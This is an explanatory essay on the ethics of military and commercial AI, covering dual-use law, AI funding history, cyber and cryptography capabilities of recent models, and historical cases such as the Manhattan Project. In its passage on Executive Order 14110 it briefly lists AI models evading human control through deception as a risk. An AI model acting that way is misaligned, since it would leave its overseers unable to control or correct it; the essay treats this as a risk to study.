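# Can military and commercial AI development be ethical? Dual use and the case for civilian alternatives

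## What is being judged when an AI programme is called ethical or unethical?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build systems able to understand language, learn, reason and solve problems. Companies now build nearly all of the most advanced systems, and their customers include hospitals, banks, students and armies. Some critics object to weapons, others to the profit motive, the way companies gather data, or what other people will do with the finished product. An AI programme, meaning any organised effort to build or apply the technology, may deserve only one of these criticisms.

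### How a general-purpose model is made

Most current AI uses deep learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the network makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

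This bulk stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Computing power (known as "compute"), data and skilled labour together bring the cost of building a leading system from scratch to hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then shapes the raw model, with less compute and a good deal of human work. Developers may train it further on narrow material, such as X-ray images, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Finally, they build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and filters to OpenAI's GPT models. If developers also give a model tools and let it take many steps towards a goal with little supervision, the result is an agent.

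These costs are why one model serves so many customers. Developers spend much of the money before they have any customers, to build a model with general ability in language, images and code. Adapting that model costs much less, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. A developer can therefore train a model once and sell it many times. It may keep the weights private and charge for access over the internet, or release an open-weight model, which anyone may download. A shop can run its customer-service chatbot on another company's model without training anything itself, and a defence ministry can use another company's model in much the same way.

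### What armed forces and companies do with it

"Military AI" covers far more than weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also includes logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis and cyber operations in its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject.

Much of the military's use of commercial AI is office work. In *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported 1.7 million users on the Pentagon's AI platform, which offers military versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI described the vast majority of military work as unclassified and document-heavy, covering personnel, logistics and contracting. The Air Force Personnel Center's official release, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's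 AI System Options*, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration. However, supplier and customer both have reason to make the arrangement sound dull, and these versions of ChatGPT and Grok handle only unclassified material, so the description leaves out classified work.

Decision-support systems are closer to the fighting. They recommend targets or actions to a person who decides. Some search satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals for possible targets, and such tools were widely used in the war between Israel and Hamas.

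Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon strikes when its sensors register heat, movement, shape or a radar signal that matches a general "target profile", such as a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. Such weapons do not require AI, and even a landmine meets the definition. Armed forces have typically used them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC warns that those limits are loosening.

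The software alone does not always determine whether a system advises or attacks. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that the same type of program might recommend a target to an officer or control the weapon directly. A military robot that uses AI only to fly or navigate is not an autonomous weapon.

Commercial uses are just as mixed. Businesses buy AI for programming, customer service and research. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that personal conversations made up between 55 and 64 per cent of the total in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, with health and wellness a leading topic in all four. Writing and technical help accounted for roughly half of the conversations about work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cites a worldwide share of 28.8 per cent for practical guidance, about twice the Australian figure. A soldier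 who uses the military ChatGPT to edit a supply contract is doing much the same work as an office worker in Lagos who uses the ordinary version.

### Purpose, funder, conduct and foreseeable use

People who call an AI programme ethical or unethical may be judging its purpose, its funder, how the work is done, or how others can be expected to use the result.

The purpose is what the people in charge mean the system to do. Judging the funder means looking at who pays and what they reward. A ministry may insist on secrecy, and investors may want an early release, even where the stated aim is harmless. Conduct covers how the builders treat people and risks during development, including whether they had permission to use their data and tested the model before releasing it. Foreseeable use covers what outsiders are likely to do with the product, whether helpful or harmful, as far as a careful developer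 could have known at the time.

In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry pays a company to train a translation model for a language with few interpreters. The ministry wants its patrols to be able to talk to villagers at checkpoints, where soldiers have shot people because of misunderstandings. The company trains the model on recordings of refugees' asylum interviews without asking the refugees. The model works well, and the company later licenses it to hospitals abroad, where nurses use it with patients who speak only that language.

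Most people would approve of the purpose, which is to stop needless shootings, though a pacifist or someone who thinks the patrols shouldn't be there might not. The funder is more worrying, because the ministry's money pulls the model towards the vocabulary of vehicles and weapons and away from that of childbirth, and the ministry could have kept the project secret. The conduct was wrong, and would have been just as wrong if a children's hospital had paid. The hospitals' foreseeable use of the model counts in the project's favour, but the company should also have foreseen that a secret police force could use it to read exiles' messages.

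The verdicts can also change independently. If a charity replaced the ministry, the refugees would still have their grievance. Even if the refugees consented, the secret police could still read the exiles' mail. And if nobody at the company thought of hospitals, the help to patients is a good result, but it is luck, and the company deserves little credit for its judgement.

Anyone who wants to pass a single judgement on "military speech research" has to decide which part or use of it they are judging. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, committed $3 million a year for five years, starting in 1971, to software that could understand continuous speech. James and Janet Baker worked on this at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the main contractors, and later founded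 Dragon Systems, which received further DARPA contracts from 1986. Disabled people were among the users of Dragon's 1990 dictation program. The brokerage Charles Schwab adopted DARPA technology to give share prices over the telephone. DARPA also supplied devices for use in Bosnia that turned spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian or Russian.

### What "civilian" can mean

The word "civilian" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an AI programme has no military purpose, that it receives no military funding, or that nobody uses its results for military purposes. Dragon's dictation software had a civilian purpose but some military funding. ChatGPT began as a privately funded product for the general public and now has a military version. In the invented case, both the purpose and the funding are military, however many patients benefit.

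Money is the easiest of these to check, because accounts record it. Purpose is harder, because a funder and a researcher can sincerely understand the same grant differently, as probably happened with DARPA's funding of AI. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran DARPA's computing office in the early 1960s, held that AI was central to the agency's mission because it was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. According to the National Research Council, leading researchers who received the funding could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications.

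An assurance of no military use is the hardest to give because it depends on what other people do. A developer can refuse to sell to an army, but it cannot recall weights that the army has already downloaded. This difficulty is part of the dual-use dilemma, the problem that a single technology serves both civilian and military ends. Proposals for a civilian alternative, an AI programme run outside both defence ministries and profit-seeking companies, address concerns about funding and, to a large extent, purpose, but they do not rule out military use.

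### Who has paid for AI

AI began with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop that launched the field, and companies paid for their own researchers. Military funding soon followed. The US Air Force funded almost all of the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many regard as the first successful piece of AI. DARPA's computing office opened in 1962, and from then through the 1990s the agency provided most of the American support for AI research.

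The terms of that support changed more than its source did. In the early years, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could spend about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. In 1969, amid the Vietnam War, public concern about the military's hold on academic science led Congress to pass the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. But DARPA's managers now had to justify AI by its immediate military value, so the amendment pushed AI research closer to military applications.

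In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. It aimed to build an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy. Federal funding for AI research rose from about $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. By then the Pentagon was paying for 95 per cent of the applied research and 59 per cent of the basic research. The programme fell short of its promised results, according to War on the Rocks, and faded away in the early 1990s.

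Companies took the lead in AI development after about 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and showed the value of large datasets and fast chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia, based on a hand-picked list kept by the research group Epoch AI.

The sums are now far larger than DARPA's. Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total for these two companies plus Google and Meta at $720 to $740 billion. Not all of this goes on AI, but AI data centres are the main reason it has risen so fast. China has a different mix of private and government funding. Quartz reports private AI investment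 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, where government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000.

Armed forces still pay for AI, largely as customers. The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI and SpaceXAI are worth up to $200 million each, roughly a thousandth of Microsoft's capital spending for one year. *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a much larger request of $54.6 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare office in fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million. That request covers more than AI. An official told Task & Purpose that it is for all unmanned systems, including purchases, training and upkeep. The money is also not yet secured. Lackey (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that parts of the Pentagon's 2027 plan relied on an extra spending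 bill that leading Republican appropriators resisted. Lackey's firm sells planning software to the military and would gain from a larger budget.

In the 1970s, someone uneasy about military AI in America could object to the source of the funding. In 2026, funding for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, is overwhelmingly commercial. Worries about who funds AI are now mostly about profit, while the main worry about the military is how it uses the models.

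### Consequences, duties and complicity

One way to judge an AI programme is by its consequences. On this view, an action is right if it leads to better results than the alternatives would have. For the translation model, this means weighing the lives it saves at checkpoints and in hospitals against the exiles it helps the police find, and asking what would have happened without it. This is difficult because the company has to decide before it knows any of those numbers.

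In other moral theories, which start from duties and rights, some acts are wrong even when the results are good. By this reasoning, the refugees had a right to be asked before anyone used their interviews, and no number of patients helped makes up for the lack of consent. The same reasoning supports the view that a machine should never make the decision to kill, however accurate it is.

Complicity concerns wrongs that somebody else commits. An engineer's share of the blame for the exiles' arrests depends on how much her work training the model contributed to them, how directly it led to them, and what she knew or should have known. People disagree about whether it also matters that another engineer would have taken the job.

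## Why is it hard to separate civilian from military AI?

The term "dual-use" has two senses. In export law, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. In research ethics, it is a technology that people can use for good or for harm, whether or not they are soldiers. An AI programme can be dual-use in one sense but not the other, so a rule written for armies may not stop criminals from misusing the technology.

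### Civil or military, helpful or harmful

The export-law definition of dual use is easier to apply than the one based on harm. EU Regulation 2021/821, which controls what European exporters may sell abroad, defines dual-use items as those that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". This includes software, as Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* notes, and anything useful for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Calling something dual-use in this sense does not imply blame. The Pentagon had a Dual Use Science and Technology Program, which shared with companies the cost of developing technology for both military and commercial use. The encyclopedia article *Double Effect and Dual Use* points out that a definition based on harm excludes such programmes.

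Security policymakers later began to worry about dual-use research as well as dual-use technologies. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology, traces this change to an influential American report from 2004. Export controls can stop a machine at the border, but they do little to limit what people learn from a published experiment.

The philosophers Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, show that whether a purpose is military is a separate question from whether it is harmful. A drug company that released a germ to sell the cure would have a harmful purpose but not a military one. An army that studied how a germ spreads through the air, purely to protect people in a just war, would have a military purpose that might be good. The same is true of AI. A soldier who edits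 a supply contract with ChatGPT is using a civilian product for a military purpose without obvious harm, while a fraudster who uses it to write scam letters does harm with no military purpose.

### The dilemma and the people who face it

Miller and Selgelid's main example is mousepox. Mice periodically overrun parts of Australia, and Australian scientists were trying to make an infectious contraceptive to control them. They accidentally created a mousepox virus so virulent that it killed even vaccinated and naturally resistant mice, and they published the result in 2001. The work was worth pursuing because it might have controlled the plagues, but it also raised the possibility that somebody would modify smallpox in the same way, and vaccination is the only defence against smallpox.

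This is the dual-use dilemma in the harm-based sense. The scientists mean well, and the danger comes from "secondary users" who use the results for their own purposes. Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge and free inquiry are good in themselves, and then ask what could override it. They see no dilemma in research meant to produce biological weapons, because they assume it is simply wrong.

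Defensive research is harder to classify as civilian or military. To protect people from a germ weapon, a laboratory has to learn how the germ infects them, gets past the immune system and spreads, which is also what a weapon-maker needs to know. In early 2001 a classified American biodefence project made vaccine-resistant anthrax to reproduce published Russian work. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, allows work for "protective" purposes and does not formally distinguish civilian purposes from military ones. Whether such a project is legitimate therefore depends largely on intentions that outsiders cannot observe. AI companies that test whether their own models can break into computers are in a similar position.

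Philosophers still disagree about how much "dual-use" should cover. Almost anything can do harm in the wrong hands, so a definition based only on possible misuse would include kitchen knives and chemistry textbooks. John Forge, in *A note on the definition of "dual use"*, argues that the classification should depend on whether people have the capacity and the will to use the thing for bad ends. This keeps the term useful, but it also means that a technology can become dual-use without changing, because a new group has learned how to misuse it. Forge's test is awkward to apply to AI, since a capable model itself adds to its users' capacities.

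Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, applies the term to a person's decision. Someone faces the dual-use problem when a project is likely to create or spread knowledge, the knowledge could serve good or bad ends, and the risk of bad use is high enough that it is unclear whether going ahead is permissible. This definition suits AI better because the same model may raise far more difficulty when its developer considers publishing the weights than when it stays inside a laboratory.

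### What the law covers now

The EU definition of dual use, read literally, covers ordinary office chatbots, since the Pentagon already uses several. An annex to the Regulation keeps this manageable by listing the items that exporters need permission to sell.

The US *Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" and focused its definition on harm. Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data and could be applied in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. Examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria counted even if it had safeguards against misuse.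 Military use alone did not make a model dual-use under the order, although it would under the EU's definition.

The EU Regulation still applies, but President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes its nearest successor, an order of 2 June 2026. The new order created a category of "covered frontier models", based on their ability in cyber operations, and asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine these models before wider release. The review is formally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it licensing in practice, because in June the government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

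The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, decides which models the executive order covers. The benchmark is classified, whereas the EU's AI Act has public criteria (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026). A military agency may therefore judge a company's product by a test the public cannot read, even if the company has never sought a military customer.

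### Why one ability serves both ends

Training adjusts one set of weights on examples of every kind, and the resulting abilities are general. For example, someone repairing a program has to find the line that mishandles its input and work out what input would trigger the fault. An attacker has to do the same, but then writes an exploit (a working method of attack) instead of fixing the line.

In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic writes that the model's strength in cybersecurity, which includes hacking, is "a direct result" of its broader ability with software. The model's skill at writing exploits is also useful to defenders, because a successful exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) credits Mythos's low rate of false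 alarms partly to this skill. A developer who removed it would leave defenders with more false alarms to check by hand.

Image recognition and planning software also have both civilian and military uses. Software that counts lorries on flooded roads for a relief agency can also count lorries in an army's convoy. Planning medicine deliveries to clinics when fuel is limited is mathematically much like planning supplies for a front line.

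Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a filter that blocks certain answers. Refusals and filters leave the underlying ability in place and hinder honest users. When Anthropic planned new filters against cyberattacks, it expected them to interfere with legitimate security work and promised a programme for professionals to apply for exemption.

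None of this depends on who funds the work. If a publicly funded civilian laboratory built an equally good programming model, that model would also be equally good at hacking.

### Drug-discovery software and poisons

It can take little work to repurpose a civilian AI tool for harm. In 2021, an invitation to speak at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on the security implications of new biology and chemistry, led researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to consider how someone might misuse the AI software they use to search for medicines. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues redirected the software to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic.

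The team meant the result as a warning, published it in 2022 without operational detail, and briefed the White House science office. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar and co-author, said the result could be a starting point for policy.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. According to the cancer-research review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software. That hazard does not depend on whether those particular molecules would work. von Csefalvay (2022) replies in *A different shade of grey* that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is a fair objection to the more alarming headlines, because a list of new poisons adds little for an attacker who cannot produce the old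 ones. But good uses are still hard to separate from bad, because drug designers need to know which molecules are poisonous in order to avoid them, and the same knowledge helps someone who is looking for poisons.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in software that people were using, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers have since fixed these flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux.

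Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million of free use. This was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, an approach that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls "differential access".

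A company can benefit from describing its product as dangerously powerful, so the outside tests matter. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, which would take human professionals days. In these controlled tests, the testers told the model to attack and gave it network access.

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence assessed Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws separately from its ability to exploit them. On about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also jumped. Mozilla, the maker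 of Firefox, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers. But the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have them.

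These findings are dual-use in both senses. The same kind of mathematics can protect a bank transfer, a hospital record and an order to a warship. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, three days earlier, the NSA had pressed the operators of America's most secret government and military networks to speed up their switch to these newer standards.

The companies argue for looking for weaknesses because people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive attempts to break them. If responsible researchers stopped, less responsible ones could still find the same weaknesses. This is a good reason to do the research, but researchers must still decide what to publish. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Those attacks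 affected no system in use. The December findings do concern cryptography in use, and the two companies are withholding their methods.

Weak cryptography may take a long time to fix because everyone who relies on it has to replace it, whereas a program's maintainers can repair a faulty line themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, while the American and British authorities have set a target of early 2031 for the wider upgrade, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The NSA has revealed that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and no upgrade will protect messages they have already copied. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, though these will presumably hinder some honest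 cryptographers too.

### An illustrative calculation: open release or restricted access?

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and must choose between publishing its weights and giving access only to vetted defenders. The figures here are imaginary and count serious break-ins over one year.

If the developer publishes the weights, defenders everywhere use the model and prevent 1,000 break-ins. Attackers also use it and cause 800 that would not otherwise have happened, so the net benefit is 200 fewer break-ins.

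If the developer restricts access, the vetted defenders prevent only 600, because many small organisations can't use the model. Attackers cause 800 only if they get the model anyway, for instance by stealing it. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected net benefit is 600 − 800*q*.

| Chance that attackers get the model anyway | Open release | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 600 − 80 = 520 |
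| 50% | 200 | 600 − 400 = 200 |
| 80% | 200 | 600 − 640 = −40 |

With these figures, restricting access allows 400 break-ins that release would have prevented and avoids 800 × (1 − *q*) attacks, so it is the better choice only if *q* is below one half. People who agree on how much good and harm the model can do may still disagree about release because they disagree about how long a company can keep a secret.

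However, the calculation assumes that the attackers' model is just as harmful when it arrives late. Project Glasswing assumes instead that defenders will have fixed many of the flaws by then. If their head start halves the damage, restricted access is worth 600 − 400*q*. It then beats open release whenever *q* is below 100 per cent and equals it at 100 per cent.

A head start is therefore very valuable if defenders use it. In August 2026, AI and security companies published an open letter urging defenders to act during this "defenders' window", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported. The window may be short, since Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead of the trend. That is long enough to repair many programs but not to replace the world's cryptography.

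Epoch AI's review also found that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws, and that some small open-weight models could already recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Defenders without access may therefore lose less than the 400 assumed here, and attackers may gain more than the 800. The evidence favours restricting this model at that time.

The sum counts all break-ins equally, though, no matter who suffers them. A small foreign hospital outside the programme may be worse off so that the customers of large American companies can be safer, and someone who thinks in terms of rights could object to that even when the total is favourable.

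### What can be separated

Some harmful knowledge is specialised enough to leave out of an AI model's training data. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers how to stop people from designing dangerous new molecules with AI, and sorts potential misusers by their resources. Removing specialised data may stop untrained individuals and perhaps small organised groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A state could recreate the missing data. Removing data suits chemistry because few people who use a general assistant need to know about nerve agents. It would not work for hacking, which mostly requires a good understanding of ordinary code.

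Developers can also restrict access according to who the user is. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its verification programme for security professionals into three tiers of access, with fewer blocked requests for those who qualify. This works only while the developer alone holds the model's weights. It also sorts people by whether they are likely to do harm rather than whether they are civilians, so an army's network defenders may qualify as easily as a hospital's.

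A third possibility is to build a narrower system. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* recommends asking whether a different approach could bring similar benefits with less risk, and often a narrower system could. For example, a model trained only to read X-rays will not find flaws in Linux. But Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' software was also narrow, and its most dangerous misuse was within its own speciality. A narrow model also lacks the generality that lets a company spread its costs over many customers.

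Civilian and military AI are easiest to separate at the weapon itself. An autonomous weapon that selects and attacks tanks needs examples of how tanks appear to its sensors, a profile of its intended targets and a connection to something that fires. An office chatbot comes with none of these, and a developer can refuse to supply them. Refusing would matter far less for intelligence analysis, military planning or cyber operations, where an army can get much of what it needs from the same model everyone else uses.

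## Can an AI technology be constrained once it has been built?

Civilian and military users share so much of the same technology that a developer worried about misuse may plan to withdraw or restrict a model once the harm becomes clear. How we should judge the developer depends partly on whether that plan is realistic, because releasing a model puts other people's safety at less risk if the developer can later take it back.

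### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge explained why such plans often fail in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what those effects will be and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that they rarely have both at once, because a technology is easy to change while it is young, but by the time its effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, calls this a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence its course.

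The later difficulty is largely political. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions adapt to a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct efforts to control it. For example, a city that has built its suburbs around cars can't easily do without them. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that they could easily reverse or correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

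The dilemma only partly applies to AI. People foresaw automated hacking and mass surveillance in general terms long ago. It is much harder to foresee when a particular model will acquire a particular ability, such as Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. But new models arrive every few months, so what testers learn from one can inform decisions about the next, an opportunity that the builders of a motorway network don't have.

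Control over AI also varies more than the dilemma implies. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, even if millions of people use it, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them.

### How models and methods spread

A model's weights are a computer file. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A thief who copies them gets the benefit of everything the developer spent on training, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice. Developers can slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. These limits are less effective against a trusted employee with physical access to the machines. A thief would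 still need expensive chips to run the model at scale.

Nobody needs to steal a model that has been released openly. Users can also remove its safeguards, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Hardware requirements still slow the spread of the largest models, because few people can run them at home. Most users rent them from hosting companies. A government could order those companies to stop offering the models, but this would hinder a casual user far more than an army with its own data centre.

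A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. Developers forbid this in their terms of service, block accounts that send suspiciously many questions, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These measures make distillation more expensive, but a company that sells answers to the public can't entirely prevent competitors from collecting them.

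Methods spread through publications and the people who know them. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and all eight researchers later left Google, most of them to start companies. Leading developers now publish less, and papers convey little of the practical skill needed for a very large training run, so imitators take longer. A government could try to keep research secret, but American courts rarely allow the US government to ban publication in advance.

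As costs fall, more developers can afford to build AI with a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 21 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of March 2023. OpenAI used less than a quarter as many to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, which scores 141 on Epoch AI's general capability index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. A rule that covered only models trained with at least as much computation as GPT-4 would have missed gpt-oss-120b, despite its higher score. A shortage of chips slows the spread of these abilities, and the newest ones remain expensive.

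Dependence makes people unwilling to give up a model even when they could. After the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Investors may also resist a withdrawal. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public. Customers can limit their dependence by keeping a second supplier and staff who can still do the work themselves.

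### The scientists of the Manhattan Project

The best-known attempt by inventors to restrain their own invention took place inside the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, helped draft the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of that danger. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, reasoned similarly. In a memoir quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he recalled deciding that the Allies needed the bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and never imagining that they should drop it themselves.

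Rotblat moved to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, in early 1944. That March, by his account, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year it became clear that Germany was not close to having a bomb, and Rotblat left. He was the only scientist to leave for moral reasons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. Security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a Pugwash history site, recounts that he was under orders not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure therefore couldn't prompt a debate inside the laboratory, and the work continued.

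Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued, with Japan as the target. At its Chicago laboratory, the physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard. In *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. They thought an attack without warning would start an arms race and ruin the chances of an agreement on international control. They also did not expect secrecy to protect the United States for long, because Soviet scientists understood the basic physics and could catch up within a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

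Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb without warning. The committee's scientific panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, considered a demonstration but reported on 16 June that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel also said it had no special competence in political or military questions.

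Szilard then tried to reach President Truman with a petition. The final version, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly announced surrender terms, and even then to consider the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard sent it through official channels, where Groves held it until 1 August. The order to bomb had gone out on 25 July, and there is no sign that Truman saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

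Not all the scientists agreed with Szilard either. In a July poll of 150 scientists at Chicago, 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, 46 per cent preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 per cent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers.

The builders lost control mainly because the army owned the factories, the uranium and plutonium, and the finished bombs, so the scientists in Chicago had nothing to withhold. Secrecy also kept their objections from the public, and even the version of the Franck Report released in 1946 had passages missing (Wellerstein, 2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*). The scientists had the most bargaining power in the early years, when the project couldn't have succeeded without them, but they were afraid of Germany then and didn't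 want to bargain. By the summer of 1945, the bomb was weeks from its first test.

An AI company that keeps its weights private has more power than the Chicago scientists had, because it can refuse a customer. Refusal can have consequences, though: the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing some military uses. If the weights get out, the company is in a worse position than the army was, because anyone who wanted to copy the bomb still had to produce uranium or plutonium, which took even the Soviet Union years.

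### Technologies that governments have restrained

Governments have had more success constraining some other inventions. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls.

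This was possible partly because a small number of companies produced most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes instead. Members also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

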